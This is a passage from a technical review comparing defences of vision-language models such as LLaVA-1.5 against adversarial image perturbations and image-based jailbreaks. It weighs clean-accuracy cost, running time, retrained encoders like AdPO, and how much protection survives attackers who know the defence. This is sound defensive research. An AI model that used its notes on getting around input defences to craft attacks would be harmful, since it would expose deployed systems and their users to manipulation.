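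When a defence uses the model itself, its running time is hard to separate from that of the answer. AMIA, for example, makes the model write an analysis of the request before it answers. AMIA's designers report 14% more running time, which would be about half a second on a 3.5-second answer, while Zhang and colleagues report 4.45 seconds. They may have counted the analysis as part of the defence, but slower hardware or a different implementation could also explain the gap. They don't state their hardware.

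The number of extra model calls is more informative than seconds alone. An image filter needs no extra calls, so its delay stays about the same however long the answer is. ECSO's average delay ranges from 0.70 to 43.53 seconds, probably because it often needs only a quick check when the attack causes a wrong label but has to generate more text in other cases. The longest times also matter, because an operator has to set a time limit that honest users don't hit.

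Leaving out the time the model takes to answer can also hide time that a defence saves. If an attack makes the model write until it reaches its length limit, a defence that stops the attack saves far more time than it takes. A fair measurement would include the total time per request on named hardware, separately for clean and attacked images. If the defence runs its slow step only on flagged images, the measurement would also have to include the false-alarm rate.

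### Comparing defences at the same clean cost

Most defences have a strength setting, and stronger settings usually protect more but remove more image detail. Two defences are therefore best compared at settings that lower clean accuracy by the same amount. Suppose a blur filter keeps 65% accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy by 8 points, while a purifier keeps 60% and lowers it by 3. If the blur keeps only 45% under attack when weakened to the same 3-point loss, the purifier is better for anyone willing to accept that loss.

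Lin and colleagues compare purifiers with simple operations in this way, which changes DC's lead on their shop pages. Against website-hardened perturbations, four-step DC keeps 16.7 points more accuracy than JPEG at quality 10, which loses more accuracy on clean images than DC does. At quality 60, JPEG and DC both lose 3.0 points on clean images, and DC's lead against the perturbations is 45.0 points.

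DC and JPEG are matched only approximately, because the drop in score each causes on clean pages is an estimate. On 200 pages, the 95% interval for this drop was −0.3 to 6.5 points for DC and 1.0 to 5.5 points for JPEG. On new pages, the estimated drop was 1.0 point for both, so DC's lead is less likely to be the result of a chance mismatch.

In tests by Chen and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5, four defences lowered the average clean score by similar amounts, 1.7 to 1.9 points, so their protection can be compared without new experiments. At an attack budget of 4/255, SmoothShift averaged 70.1, AOM 61.5, CSR (a method that corrects an image's frequency content) 49.3 and BaRT 39.7. Total variation minimisation averaged 55.8 but lost only 0.9 points on clean images, so a stronger setting might bring it closer to SmoothShift and AOM.

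Defences need to be compared at similar losses on clean images, measured on the task that matters to the user. On TextVQA, SmoothShift lost 2.8 points on clean images and AOM only 1.7, which makes their scores under attack, 42.4 and 34.1, harder to compare. Without its smoothing step, SmoothShift still moves the image. This version lost 1.8 points on clean images, nearly the same as AOM, and scored 40.4 under attack, about 6 points higher than AOM.

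### Retraining the encoder instead

An owner of the model's weights can retrain the encoder once instead of running a defence on every image. Chen and colleagues list two models retrained this way beside SmoothShift. The table gives averages over their two captioning and two question-answering datasets.

| Model | Clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LLaVA-1.5 | 80.65 | 16.15 |
| R-LLaVA-G, a robust variant | 65.88 | 45.10 |
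| LLaVA-1.5 with AdPO's encoder | 75.08 | 32.68 |
| Plain LLaVA-1.5 with SmoothShift | 78.97 | 70.08 |

The comparison favours the last row, because its attacker computed the perturbations without taking SmoothShift into account. An attack on a retrained model normally uses the retrained weights, so the attacker already has the whole defence. Retraining also protects less well beyond moderate perturbation budgets. At 16/255, R-LLaVA-G averages about 13, compared with 6.3 for plain LLaVA and 57.0 for SmoothShift.

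AdPO's row understates its benefit for a different reason. Its scores match those that Liu and colleagues published, but their plain LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.1 on clean TextVQA images, compared with 48.6 in the mixed table. AdPO loses 1.6 points against their baseline, but the loss appears to be 13.1 points in the mixed table.

AdPO treats resistance to attacks as a preference between two descriptions. Liu and colleagues connect CLIP's encoder to a language model with only 450 million parameters, which keeps training cheap. This small VLM describes a clean image $x$ with the text $y$ and an attacked copy $x'$ with the text $y'$. Training then lowers

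$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x')}{\pi_0(y'\mid x')}\right),$$

where $\pi$ gives the current model's probabilities, $\pi_0$ those of the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the clean description becomes more probable for the clean image and the attacked description becomes less probable for the attacked one. A second term rewards the clean description when the model sees the attacked image. Only the encoder changes, and it then replaces the original one in LLaVA.

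The averages below come from their scores on the same four datasets. TeCoA and FARE are earlier ways of retraining CLIP.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Clean | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.15 | 1.03 |
| TeCoA | 61.63 | 19.05 |
| FARE | 71.15 | 20.15 |
| AdPO | 75.08 | 32.68 |

AdPO almost eliminates the drop in score on clean images, but under attack it recovers less than half of the clean score. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that recovery is limited because a replacement encoder has to work with an existing language model. The new encoder's vectors must therefore stay close to CLIP's, which limits how far training can change them.

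They removed this constraint by retraining LLaVA's projector and language model around an already robust encoder. Compared with replacement encoders, this raised caption scores under strong attacks by 28 CIDEr points and question-answering accuracy by 11.7% on average. To choose an encoder before this long training, they learned a linear map from each candidate's vectors to CLIP's and tested the result under a weak attack. Encoders trained on attacked images with captions from the web did well, while those trained to resist attacks only on ImageNet did poorly.

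Adversarial training of the whole VLM helped only when the encoder was already robust, raising CIDEr by 1.9 points and accuracy by 4.3%. With ordinary CLIP as the starting encoder, it lowered scores on both clean and attacked images.

Malik and colleagues also tried random image transformations on ordinary models. These raised scores from near zero to about the level of the robust models when the attacker had the weights but didn't know about the transformations. SmoothShift's results are similar and have the same main weakness.

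An owner can also combine an input defence with a retrained encoder. Chen and colleagues put SmoothShift in front of CLIP classifiers retrained with TeCoA and FARE, and attacked the retrained weights at 4/255. SmoothShift gave higher accuracy than the other input defences they compared on all eight image collections. The attacker again didn't know about SmoothShift, but the retrained encoder should still offer some protection if an attacker finds a way around the random movements. Testing a full VLM with an attack that targets both SmoothShift and the encoder would show how much protection remains.

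### The main defences side by side

Scores under attack and losses on clean images are comparable only between rows with the same test. The two four-task tests use the same datasets at 4/255, but plain LLaVA-1.5's clean average differs between them. A dash means there is no suitable figure.

| Defence | Test | Under attack, without → with defence | Clean cost, points | Pixels changed | Added seconds | Extra VLM answers | If the attacker knows the defence |
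|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothShift | Four tasks, 80.65 clean | 16.2 → 70.1 | 1.7 | nearly all | — | 0 | loses part of its protection |
| Total variation | Four tasks, 80.65 clean | 16.2 → 55.8 | 0.9 | nearly all | — | 0 | — |
| DPS | Four tasks, 80.65 clean | 16.2 → 16.2 | 7.4 | three added crops | — | at least 3 | — |
| R-LLaVA-G | Four tasks, 80.65 clean | 16.2 → 45.1 | 14.8 | none | — | 0 | score already assumes this |
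| AdPO | Four tasks, 76.15 clean | 1.0 → 32.7 | 1.1 | none | — | 0 | score already assumes this |
| DiffPure | Four tasks, 76.15 clean | 1.0 → 64.1 | 11.1 | nearly all | 2.3 | 0 | — |
| DiffCAP | Four tasks, 76.15 clean | 1.0 → 71.6 | 2.7 | nearly all | 1.1 | 0 | 25% → 10% on shop pages |
| JPEG, quality 60 | Shop pages, 64/255 | at most 28% → 40.0% | 3.0 | nearly all | about 0.01 | 0 | 8.3% |
| DC, 4 steps | Shop pages, 64/255 | at most 28% → 87.5% | 3.0 | nearly all | 4.2 | 3 | 57.5% |
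| SIGN | Attacks stopped, fixed goals | 30% → 86% | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0 | tried, no figures |
| AMIA | Attacks stopped, jailbreaks | 52% → 91% | about 2 | 18.75% | 0.5 to 4.5 | 0, but longer answers | — |
| GTM | Attacks stopped, fixed text | 0% → 97% | about 0 | none; deletes 5% of tokens | 0.2 | 0 | — |
| PDA | VQAv2, 2/255 | 44.5% → 75.4% | −0.9 | none | 11 | 14 | — |
| VALD | Caption score, 0 to 1 | 0.27–0.44 → 0.67–0.72 | 0.00 | none if it passes | 0.1, or 21 if flagged | 0, or 11 if flagged | — |

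The last column limits comparisons even within one test. DiffCAP's 71.6 and AdPO's 32.7 share a baseline, but only AdPO was tested against an attacker with full access to the defended system. DiffCAP's lead could shrink or disappear if the attacker optimised the perturbation through its purifier.

For text in images, the choice between SmoothShift and retraining is clearer. On TextVQA at 4/255, the retrained R-LLaVA-G scored 14.9, and SmoothShift stayed above the undefended model's 10.9 in the adaptive test, so SmoothShift would be about 4 points behind at worst. On clean TextVQA images, SmoothShift is about 20 points ahead, with 45.8 against R-LLaVA-G's 25.3. A service that mostly reads unaltered documents would therefore lose far more than it gained by switching to R-LLaVA-G.
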